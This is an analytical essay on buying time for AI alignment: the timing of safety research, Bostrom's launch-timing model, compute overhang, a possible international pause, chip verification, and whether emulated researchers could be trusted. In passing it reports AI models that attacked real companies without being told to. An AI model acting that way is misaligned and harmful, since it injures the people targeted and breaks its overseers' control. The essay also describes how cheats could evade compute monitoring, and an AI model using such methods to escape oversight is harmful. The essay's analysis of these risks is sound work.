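The value of a year also depends on when it comes. In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group, Toby Ord called the main argument for doing the work later "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what it will look like, so early researchers may solve the wrong problem, or one that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that an hour of specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as an hour done later.

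Ord thought other work was worth more when done early. Someone who recruits researchers, learns a skill or redirects a field benefits from it in every later year. He also allowed for research with many sequential stages, but he was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business needed a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25 years in Soares's illustration.

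When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If the faster forecasts of 2026 are right, much of the late period he had in mind has already begun, and his argument now supports direct work on alignment. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to know when AI will transform the world, so people should plan a portfolio of work, some of it useful if that happens soon and some only if it happens late.

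Safety research done late has a great advantage because researchers can study the dangerous system itself, or something close to it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls the expected burst of progress a "safety windfall". He imagines researchers testing the real system under controlled conditions and using its abilities to speed up their own work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow.

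In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for the next year, then 5 per cent a year for five years. At these rates, it removes nearly half of the risk in the first 16 months and less than a quarter of what is left in the following five years. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the argument and didn't measure them.

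A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* also values late time highly, guessing that each doubling of the period between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future's value. Lengthening that period from one year to two would then be worth as much as lengthening it from ten years to twenty.

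Soares expects people to have only a handful of years once early AGI exists, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, AI companies are bad at keeping secrets, and excited researchers will persuade themselves that it is safe to continue. He therefore wants people to start on foundations early, but he is pessimistic about the theoretical research he favours and doesn't want everyone to work on it.

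Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system to study. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that their theoretical work in those years achieved very little and left the field with misleading ideas. She compares the period to a pause and expects a real pause to have the same effect, because researchers could only test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered already fairly well aligned.

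Belrose's comparison is weaker for a pause that begins now. Researchers would still have models far more capable than GPT-4, including some that have attacked real companies without being told to. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so experiments could continue. Her point still applies to any danger that appears only in stronger systems.

If these arguments are right, the most useful kind of extra time depends on the stage of research. Late research depends heavily on experiments, so a slowdown is especially useful then. Emulated researchers would gain most from their speed in early theoretical work, which involves less waiting. But Belrose thinks this is the work where people go wrong, and a team that avoided slow experiments might spend centuries of thinking time building on a false assumption.

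### Bostrom's case against a long wait

A calendar year has so far looked like the best kind of extra time, but it also has the biggest downside. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. A superintelligence that went well might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but could die by waiting too long.

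The simplest version of his model offers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. People alive today can expect about 40 more years of life on average. Bostrom supposes that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

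(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The fuller version allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk of launching today, and let r be the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a success, 1/1,400. The launch date that gives the highest life expectancy is then

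t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. Rearranging the formula shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and they should launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

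| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If research is very slow, people die while they wait and gain little safety in return. If it is very fast, they soon have most of the benefit.

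The best wait in Bostrom's analysis depends on the assumptions. It gets longer if the distant future is given less weight, because the centuries of extra life count for less. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, as well as longer. Giving priority to the worst off also shortens it, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not survive a delay.

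When Bostrom includes the safety windfall, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists but before anyone fully deploys it. Reaching AGI sooner is also best in many cases, because the windfall then begins earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's request for an extra year or two near the frontier fits this advice fairly well. A halt of several decades before AGI fits it only if the starting risk is extremely high.

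That exception covers Yudkowsky and Soares's view. With a starting risk of 99 per cent and research that removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in the basic model is 35.5 years. If research makes no progress, it is best never to launch. Bostrom's model can't settle his argument with MIRI because they disagree about its inputs.

### Whose lives the model counts

The assumed constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year overstates how many people would die in the early years of waiting. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year among the world's roughly eight billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, putting the actual death rate of just under 0.8 per cent into Bostrom's formula lowers the acceptable risk from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The right figure lies between the two, because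 the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

The model also counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. But if everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, and many people think this would be a much greater loss than eight billion deaths. Binder's earlier paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes future generations into account and weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. It finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could still be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

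This choice can change the best waiting time from months to decades. Suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something other than AI destroys humanity, and that research still removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. It is then best to launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, that means waiting about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

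In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argues that concern for existing people alone shouldn't decide what society does. The reply is that voters and governments usually consider even fewer people, since they care little about distant generations and not much about foreigners. That may describe politics accurately, but it is a weak reason to base policy only on the interests of existing people.

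Existing people also care about more than how long they live. As commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* point out, they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom thinks concern for family may roughly cancel out, because older people would wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people would hurry for their parents' sake. This doesn't address people's wish for humanity to continue.

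In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who thought Anthropic's slowdown was hopelessly short, calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has less time than most people to wait for a cure for ageing, but he worries more that AI will kill him before he is 65.

The deaths during a delay still matter. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay, and a successful superintelligence could have prevented some of those deaths. Less dangerous AI might reduce that number during a halt, and Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for medical technology. Bostrom thinks effective treatments for ageing would make a much longer wait worthwhile, though he expects new medicines to take years to test and distribute.

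### Compute overhang

Delay might also make the eventual arrival of superintelligence more dangerous. It could create a compute overhang, which is computing power that accumulates during a pause and permits a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites the World Wide Web as a similar case, since it became a household name very quickly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems.

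Belrose thinks most pauses would restrict AI software but leave hardware research alone, because ordinary electronics and science use the same chips. The computing power that a given sum buys has doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much more powerful models.

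She thinks almost all of the risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. When each system is only a little more capable than the last, people can find its faults in time and use the older system to help check the new one. After a large jump, they might have a system that neither they nor their trusted AI systems understand.

How large the jump would be depends partly on how fast developers progress after a pause. They might resume at their old pace, or they might quickly catch up to where they would have been. In *Cruxes for overhang*, the research group AI Impacts thinks the answer is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. Suppose a five-year pause begins when superintelligence is five years away. Superintelligence would arrive ten years after the pause begins if developers resume at the old pace, or seven years after if extra computing power lets them cover the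 remaining distance in two.

In the seven-year case, the pause still delays superintelligence by two years, but the final approach takes two years instead of five. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that an overhang makes a pause less useful from the claim that it makes a pause harmful. The example supports only the first claim. To show harm, someone would have to argue that the three years lost near the end were worth more than the five spent paused. They could be, if late research is as valuable as Bostrom thinks, but a pause can also start late or end gradually.

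Evidence from other industries is mildly reassuring. AI Impacts concluded that other technologies had not shown an overhang of this kind. A commenter objected that AI may be different. Progress in many technologies stops when research on them stops, but AI may depend more on computing power, which can keep getting cheaper during a pause.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to their book. They don't see how building more AI systems as early as possible would solve alignment. They also note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the overhang in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His conduct is a reason to distrust him on this subject, but it doesn't show that an overhang is harmless.

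A treaty could prevent much of the build-up. The draft by Scher and colleagues would track new chips and restrict research into more efficient ones, so Belrose's 16-fold figure wouldn't apply directly. The present overhang may also be small. The writer Anton Leicht counts this among the reasons not to pause, according to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, which disputes most of his argument. He thinks current conditions for AI development are better than average and that a pause would replace them with unpredictable ones.

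Emulation might create an overhang through the hardware it needs, though not by delaying AI. Schons estimates that a project with a thousand emulated researchers would need about 20 million GPUs. If the project's owners changed their minds, they could use those GPUs to train AI systems, and so could anyone who seized them. An emulation project would therefore need controls on its hardware even if its researchers were entirely trustworthy.

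### Careful developers and careless ones

A pause may also change who builds superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, describes this as burning time in a race. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one could make them lose their lead without any benefit.

Belrose expects researchers who care little about safety to move to countries without a pause, or to work remotely for labs there. Illegal labs might rent computing power abroad. Governments outside the agreement would see a chance to overtake those inside it, and relations between them could become hostile enough for war. Even if every country joined, she thinks the power needed to enforce a worldwide pause would make permanent tyranny too likely.

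Bostrom lists many of the same dangers and adds that an exemption for national security could push AI development into the military. He finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive, partly because it can't easily become permanent, though leading developers are currently only a few months ahead.

Emulated researchers could make better use of such a lead. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, six months at five times human speed would produce about 1.8 years of ordinary progress. The developer could get this without asking competitors to stop or making patients wait longer for new medicines. But it would need chips to run the emulations. If it took them from its own AI research, it would fall behind faster, and its competitors would gain from its caution just as they would from a pause.

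### Faster research and longer waits

Bostrom's formula suggests that faster research does not simply remove the need for delay. Suppose that ordinary researchers remove 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year and that emulations running at five times human speed replace all of them on the first day. The table combines his formula with the one for waiting on experiments, again as an illustration.

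| Researchers | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Emulated, half of the work can't be sped up | 2.9 years | 8.1 years | 12% |
| Emulated, a tenth can't be sped up | 3.2 years | 5.6 years | 6% |

When the starting risk is 50 per cent, faster researchers shorten the best wait by up to four years, and fewer people die in the meantime. When it is 20 per cent, they make a longer wait worthwhile, because each year of waiting removes much more risk than it would without them. In both cases superintelligence is safer when it arrives.

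This works only if the emulations are ready on the first day. If governments hold back superintelligence for twenty years so that scientists can develop emulation, the delay involves the same loss of life, overhang and enforcement as any other halt of that length.

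## Whether emulation needs a pause, and how long a pause could last

Emulations would have to arrive before superintelligence to be an alternative to slowing AI down, which is how people who call emulation a "third way" to buy time present it. On the faster AI forecasts, emulations would arrive about twenty years too late, so someone would have to hold AI back while scientists built them.

### Why emulation probably needs a pause

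Binder, whose memo estimated that a modest emulation grant would bring AI closer by about a day, doesn't see how emulations could matter if AI development continues freely. Even with human-level AI to do the neuroscience, the first emulation would take about a year to build. Ordinary AI systems would keep improving during that year, and would then do the same work for a small fraction of the price. Binder also considers a plan to make an emulation more and more intelligent until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. The plan would require every developer to stop improving ordinary AI, even though ordinary AI would already be better than the emulation and easier to improve. Binder thinks this is unlikely without a global moratorium.

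*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a speculative essay, reaches the same conclusion about a different technique. It proposes simulating the growth of a human nervous system from the beginning instead of scanning a brain. Simulated chemistry would yield models of proteins, then of the working parts of a cell, then of whole cells. At each level, developers would fit the simulation to experimental data and train a model that needs less compute to imitate it. An emulation has to form and prune connections to learn, so any useful emulation project has to model some brain development anyway, and modelling all of it might not be much harder. But the result would be a new person, with no research experience and no record of good conduct.

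The essay allows for either a long pause or a short one, though it calls the short version "a far shot". In a long pause, developers stop before reaching human-level AI and human scientists build the emulations, which would take about 22 years on Schons's optimistic date. In a short pause, developers stop at human level and AI finishes the engineering in a year or so. The short pause is much easier to sustain, but it has to hold when every leading developer is close to superintelligence.

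Emulation might not need either if AI advances as slowly as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects, but recent progress makes that risky to count on.

A pause could also hinder emulation. One commenter on *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* objected that a general halt to AI would stop the successors of AlphaFold, which the project would need for its protein models. The reply was that most people who want a pause would apply it only to general-purpose models above some level of capability. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes a similar distinction.

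Running the finished emulation would be harder to fit into such a treaty. Binder estimates that an efficient emulation at human speed performs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would pass the draft's training-run limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 to 39 days. An emulation that learns changes its own synapses as it runs, much as training changes an AI model, so governments would have to decide whether to count this as training. Inspectors would then have to determine whether a set of 20,000 chips was running a person or training a forbidden model.

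### Whether a halt needs emulated or enhanced researchers

If a halt needs a way out, as Benson-Tilsen argues, emulation looks like a weak candidate when the halt is long. Suppose a halt begins now and emulations with a speed-up of 5 arrive 22 years later. By the formula in the first section, they would catch up with an equally large biological team only after 27.5 years. In Soares's imaginary alignment problem, the longest pieces take 25 years each. Biological researchers who started on the first day would finish them after 25 years, and the emulations after 27 at the earliest.

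The emulations would finish first if the longest pieces of work took 50 years, since they would need only ten years after their arrival. They would not help if the problem is beyond the judgement of today's researchers, because they would be copies of those researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that it is, so on their view enhancement is the more promising way out.

Ordinary research might also be enough. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let researchers keep experimenting on existing models, and narrow AI systems built for particular tasks could give theorists more to test their ideas on. Nobody knows how quickly this work would reduce the risk. If it removed 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, one of the rates in Bostrom's table, it would remove about 90 per cent in 22 years, before the first emulation ran. At 1 per cent a year it would remove only about 20 per cent, and the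 case for better researchers would be much stronger.

In a short pause, emulations that arrived after a year would take another three months to catch up with the biological team. But human-level AI would have been available for research from the first day. The emulations would be worth building only if people trusted them more than the AI. Even then, people who didn't trust the AI to study alignment would have to let it help build the emulations.

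A way out also matters because a halt might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett points to philosophers who have contemplated very long delays. Toby Ord has argued for a "long reflection" before irreversible projects such as AGI, and William MacAskill has suggested it might last a million years. Two decades ago, Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point.

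### Binder's model of a fragile halt

If emulation needs a halt, early funding for it is valuable mainly because emulations might then arrive before the halt collapses. Binder's model of this applies to the short pause. Suppose emulations take T months to build, and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts long enough is e^(−hT). If funding brings the emulations forward by Δ months, that chance rises by

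e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ Δ × h × e^(−hT)

This gain is the chance that the halt would have collapsed during the last Δ months of the work. It is small if the halt is very stable, because the emulations arrive in time anyway, and small if the halt is very unstable, because they arrive too late anyway. The gain is largest, at Δ/(eT), when h = 1/T, so that the halt lasts on average as long as the work. Here e is about 2.718.

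Binder assumes that the work takes 12 months and that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 of a month. The gain is then at most about 0.9 per cent. Since h is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable value, Binder uses 0.3 per cent and multiplies it by three more guesses:

- a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people offer some safety benefit that nothing cheaper provides
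- a 10 per cent chance that, if so, world politics permits a moratorium
- a reduction of 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points, in existential risk if the emulations arrive in time

The product is 0.03 basis points, or about three chances in a million of preventing an existential catastrophe, which works out to 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Binder thinks returns diminish quickly, so the first $10 million might be worth spending, at 1.5 basis points per billion, while $1 billion would achieve only 0.05 basis points per billion.

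The weakest number is probably the 0.3 months. Binder expects everything the field does before AGI to save one month if AGI is five years away, and two months if it is ten years away. The slowest step will be learning how neurons change with experience, which Binder thinks needs AI close to human level. That AI would also redo most of the work people had done before. The table keeps h at one in twelve and changes only the months saved.

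| Months saved out of 12 | Chance that the halt lasts long enough | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | None |
| 0.3 | 37.7% | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 40.0% | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 47.2% | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 60.7% | 23.9 points |

Saving six months is worth about 26 times as much as saving 0.3 months. If $100 million could save six months, and Binder's other guesses stayed the same, the result would rise from 0.3 to nearly 8 basis points per billion dollars. Even if it took $1 billion, the result would be about 0.8, or 16 times Binder's figure for a grant of that size. Learning the rules takes 3 to 12 months of the schedule, so a project that had worked them out in advance could conceivably save six months. Binder may well be right that no project will, but the conclusion depends on this one judgement about neuroscience, which nobody has yet tested with a large programme.

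Other assumptions make the model too favourable. It treats the problem as solved once the first emulation exists. If the emulations then needed two years to do their research, the halt would need to last 36 months instead of 12, and the best possible gain from saving 0.3 of a month would fall to about 0.3 per cent. The collapse rate is also unlikely to be constant. A halt might be most fragile in its first months, before inspectors knew where the chips were, or after an election. In the other direction, the model omits a benefit of ending a stable halt sooner, which is that superintelligence might save some of the people who would otherwise die waiting.

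The same formula shows how much harder the long pause is to sustain. This table, which goes beyond Binder's memo, gives the chance that a halt lasts until each group of researchers is ready.

| Average length of such a halt | Emulations built with human-level AI (1 year) | Emulations on Schons's optimistic date (22 years) | First enhanced children at work (35 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82% | 1% | 0.1% |
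| 10 years | 90% | 11% | 3% |
| 30 years | 97% | 48% | 31% |
| 100 years | 99% | 80% | 70% |

Greenblatt expects strong international cooperation to produce a halt of about ten years on average. That would probably be long enough for the short route, but not for the others.

### What inspectors could find

A halt is more likely to last if each side can see that the other is obeying it. Inspectors would have to monitor known chips, track new ones and find any that a country has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first.

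Chips in a monitored building are the easiest to control, because inspectors can have the power cut off if they can't tell what the chips are doing. New chips can also be controlled while so few companies can make them. ASML produces only about 60 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, so it would be hard to sell one unnoticed.

Hidden chips are a much harder problem. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Analysts using satellite images can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling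 equipment, but may miss smaller ones.

Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft's training limit. 1,000 would need about twelve days, and 10,000 a little over a day. Passing the limit would not in itself be a disaster, since dozens of existing models already have. A secret training run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 H100s about four months and 1,000 H100s more than three years. A cheat could shorten this by splitting the work among several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that as this technique improves, it may become difficult to exempt even sites with a few hundred chips from monitoring.

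Engineers are working on better ways to check what known chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. It does not cover how to find hidden clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work. Power meters can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and presumably couldn't distinguish it from an emulated brain either.

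Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. They include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Built-in meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough, so a treaty signed today might have to work without them for five and a half to eight years. By then, more countries may be able to produce advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the meters.

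Until the hardware is ready, much of the verification would depend on people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks. They expect clever cheats to evade the three that use chips, network taps and sensors until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could start much sooner. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A project with thousands of employees would struggle to stay secret, but one with twenty might not.

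### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

Even with good inspectors, a halt would become harder to enforce if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer chips. The table shows how many H100s it would take to match what 10,000 can do today if efficiency kept improving during a halt, either at the recent rate of threefold a year or more slowly.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
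|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 41 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Half as fast | 640 | 41 | Fewer than 1 |
| A quarter as fast | 2,500 | 640 | 41 |

The smallest numbers are unrealistic, because one chip doesn't have enough memory to train a leading model. But the table shows why a limit on computing power can't last for decades unless the halt also suppresses research. If research continued at its old pace, a dangerous project would shrink in five years from something satellites can see to something that fits in a few server racks.

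A halt should slow this research even without inspectors in every laboratory, because many improvements come from experiments that need more chips each year. In one run of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, stopping the growth of computing power at the start of 2027 delayed the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping that growth at the start of 2029 delayed automation by only about a year. A ban on the research itself would slow progress further, though small secret groups might ignore it.

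*AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes a way to adjust the limits as this happens. The proposal is modelled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would cap AI capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two or three years to reach a dangerous system. If a better algorithm leaked, governments would lower the cap or allow each organisation fewer chips.

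By this standard, the ceiling may already need to be below the frontier. The essay puts fully automated AI research only one or two years away and tentatively favours destroying GPT-6 and Anthropic's most advanced models. Destroying them would gain only a little time, because models anyone can download are six to eight months behind.

The higher the ceiling on permitted AI, the faster a cheat can get from there to superintelligence. A ceiling low enough to leave two or three years of warning would rule out the human-level AI that, on the short route, is supposed to build the emulations in one year. Governments would have to accept much less warning or go back to waiting decades for human scientists to build them.

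The Iran deal is also a discouraging precedent. The United States agreed to it in 2015 and left in 2018. *AI breakout time* argues that the deal failed because of politics and that its design was sound. That may be true, but the collapse rate in Binder's model includes political failures too, and better inspections can prevent only some of them.

### Where governments stand

By late November 2026, the United States and China had begun to talk about AI risks but had not agreed to limit AI development. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. This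 resembles the modest first stage that Scher and colleagues recommend, before limits and inspections.

President Trump seems unlikely to go further soon. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said leaders had to manage the technology's bad elements very carefully. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with that of President Xi, who had called that summer for AI to remain "always under human control", with more laws, monitoring and early warning. Xi sounds more open to a treaty, but China has not had to show whether it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

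The two presidents did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the agreement will not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories need to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over chips. They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

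Chip restrictions may slow China, but they also encourage it to build its own supply chain, which would make new chips harder to track under a later treaty. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy and is probably many years behind. If he is right, governments could still control the supply of new chips through a handful of companies for some years.

The European Union has binding rules on AI, but they do not halt its development. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer may still build the model, even though this threshold is ten times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. Ansari adds that the EU relies on companies' own figures for computing power and has no independent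 technical means of checking them. The EU might contribute most to a halt through its industry, since ASML is Dutch and Carl Zeiss, the only supplier of optics for ASML's machines, is German.

None of this suggests that Binder's 10 per cent chance of a moratorium is too low for the next year or two. A crisis could quickly make one more likely. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep international cooperation in a relatively short time. The July attack on Hugging Face prompted laboratories to pause some of their own work, but governments have not responded with limits on training. A halt long enough for human scientists to develop emulation would have to survive at least five American presidential elections, and under the draft treaty any member could leave with a year's notice.

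## Whether emulated researchers could be trusted, and whether using them is permissible

A halt might last long enough for scientists to build emulations, but an emulated researcher would cost far more to run than an AI system. She would be worth the expense only if people had better reason to trust her. The usual reason given is that a copied human keeps human values. That is enough only if the copy is accurate, her values survive years of unusual work, and the original was trustworthy.

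### Deducing what a person would do

A model trained on behaviour has to extrapolate beyond its examples. How it does so depends on its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that favour some continuations over others. Two models could match every decision a researcher has ever made but differ in what they predict she would do if someone offered her control of a government, and nobody could tell from the recorded decisions which prediction was right.

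In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad argues that a good enough scan avoids this problem. The scan would capture the physical causes of the researcher's behaviour, so simulating them would be a way to deduce what she does next, and inductive biases would no longer affect the prediction.

Davidad's own plan still involves some guessing, because a machine-learning system would have to learn from examples how neurons behave. But guessing about neurons is safer than guessing about people. Scientists can't test how a researcher would act in a situation that has never occurred, such as a temptation nobody has faced before. Even then, each of her neurons would receive much the same kinds of signals as on any other day, and scientists can test large numbers of neurons under those ordinary conditions.

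Learned imitations lack this protection, even if developers train them on neural activity. Smaller networks trained to reproduce an emulation lack it too. Binder guesses that such a network could probably copy the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could copy how the person's beliefs develop over months or years.

Imitations have one practical advantage over emulations: the person is still alive, so developers can give her and her imitation the same new problem and compare the answers. A scan destroys the brain, so developers could compare an emulation only with records made beforehand.

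### Errors that act like a drug

An emulation that gets the brain's rules wrong may not behave like the person it copies. Binder points out that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that the brain's fast processes tolerate errors well. The slower processes behind learning and mood are more delicate, and small errors in them could act like a drug or an illness, so Binder worries that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

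Scientists might also leave out something important. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025) emphasises that the brain regulates itself through many mechanisms, over periods from milliseconds to years. One commenter on davidad's plan noted that the worm C. elegans does some of its learning through proteins inside individual neurons rather than the connections between them. If human brains do the same, a scan of the synapses and membranes would miss part of what a person has learned.

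An obviously insane emulation would be useless, but her operators would notice. An error that left an emulation's intellect intact but made her slightly less compassionate or more suspicious of other people would be more dangerous, because she could do excellent research for years before anyone noticed the change.

Even a perfect emulation would change with experience. At five times human speed, an emulated researcher would live through twenty years during a four-year lead. Many people change their politics or religion over twenty years, usually while surrounded by friends and relatives who can tell them when they are becoming strange. The emulation would spend those years mostly with other emulations, studying a problem that might decide humanity's future.

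Her operators couldn't find out what twenty years of this would do to her without running a copy for twenty subjective years, which would use up the whole lead. They could instead start a test copy one calendar year before the working copy. The test copy would always be five subjective years ahead, so they could stop the work if the test copy began to behave badly. The delay would reduce the working copy's thinking time from twenty years to fifteen. The test would help only if both copies changed in similar ways, and they might not, because they would have different experiences.

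### Choosing whom to copy

An emulation would keep a person's bad values as well as the good ones. Some people place no value on others and hide it very well, and a perfect emulation of such a person would be dangerous and hard to detect. Decent people are a risk too, because power might corrupt them. No human has ever been able to copy themselves or think several times faster than all their supervisors. A person's past conduct is therefore limited evidence of how their emulation would behave, and the person may not be able to predict it either.

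Careful selection should help, but the project could choose only among people willing to let a scan destroy their brains. A commenter on davidad's plan expected them to be very unusual and possibly dangerous fanatics. Another answered that astronauts also volunteer for dangerous missions, and imagined "uploadonauts" who would train extensively before being scanned. The first commenter replied that astronauts expect to come home, whereas a scan certainly kills the body and may produce a damaged mind. Others mentioned mountaineers who accepted terrible odds, and people who are already dying of cancer. There are probably enough volunteers in total, but it would be hard to find one who is also a first-rate researcher of exceptionally good character.

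The project could also have several emulations check one another. Suppose that each person it chooses has a 5 per cent chance of becoming dangerous once emulated, and that every important decision needs six votes out of ten. If the ten emulations are copies of one person and all change in the same way, the chance of a dangerous majority is 5 per cent. If they come from ten different people whose risks are independent, the chance is about three in a million. The chance that at least one of the ten became dangerous would still be 40 per cent, so the others would have to be able to stop any dangerous one from acting alone.

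The risks wouldn't be fully independent, however, because all ten emulations would run on the same software. An error in the learning rules that made one emulation callous could do the same to the others. The project would also have to pay for nine more scans.

Testing in stages could catch errors in the software. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* describes a test called the "neural pretty printer". Engineers start with an artificial neural network that performs a known computation, convert it into a realistic model of brain tissue and simulate a scan of it. If their methods can't recover the original network from the simulated scan, they aren't ready to scan a person. Tests on organoids and animals would follow. These tests wouldn't show how a person copes with power. The project would have to give an emulated researcher more responsibility in small steps, and it couldn't test her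 on the largest step beforehand without deceiving her about what was real.

### Whether AI systems are easier to check

Binder questions whether a human emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Binder argues that people can see much more of what happens inside language models and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them.

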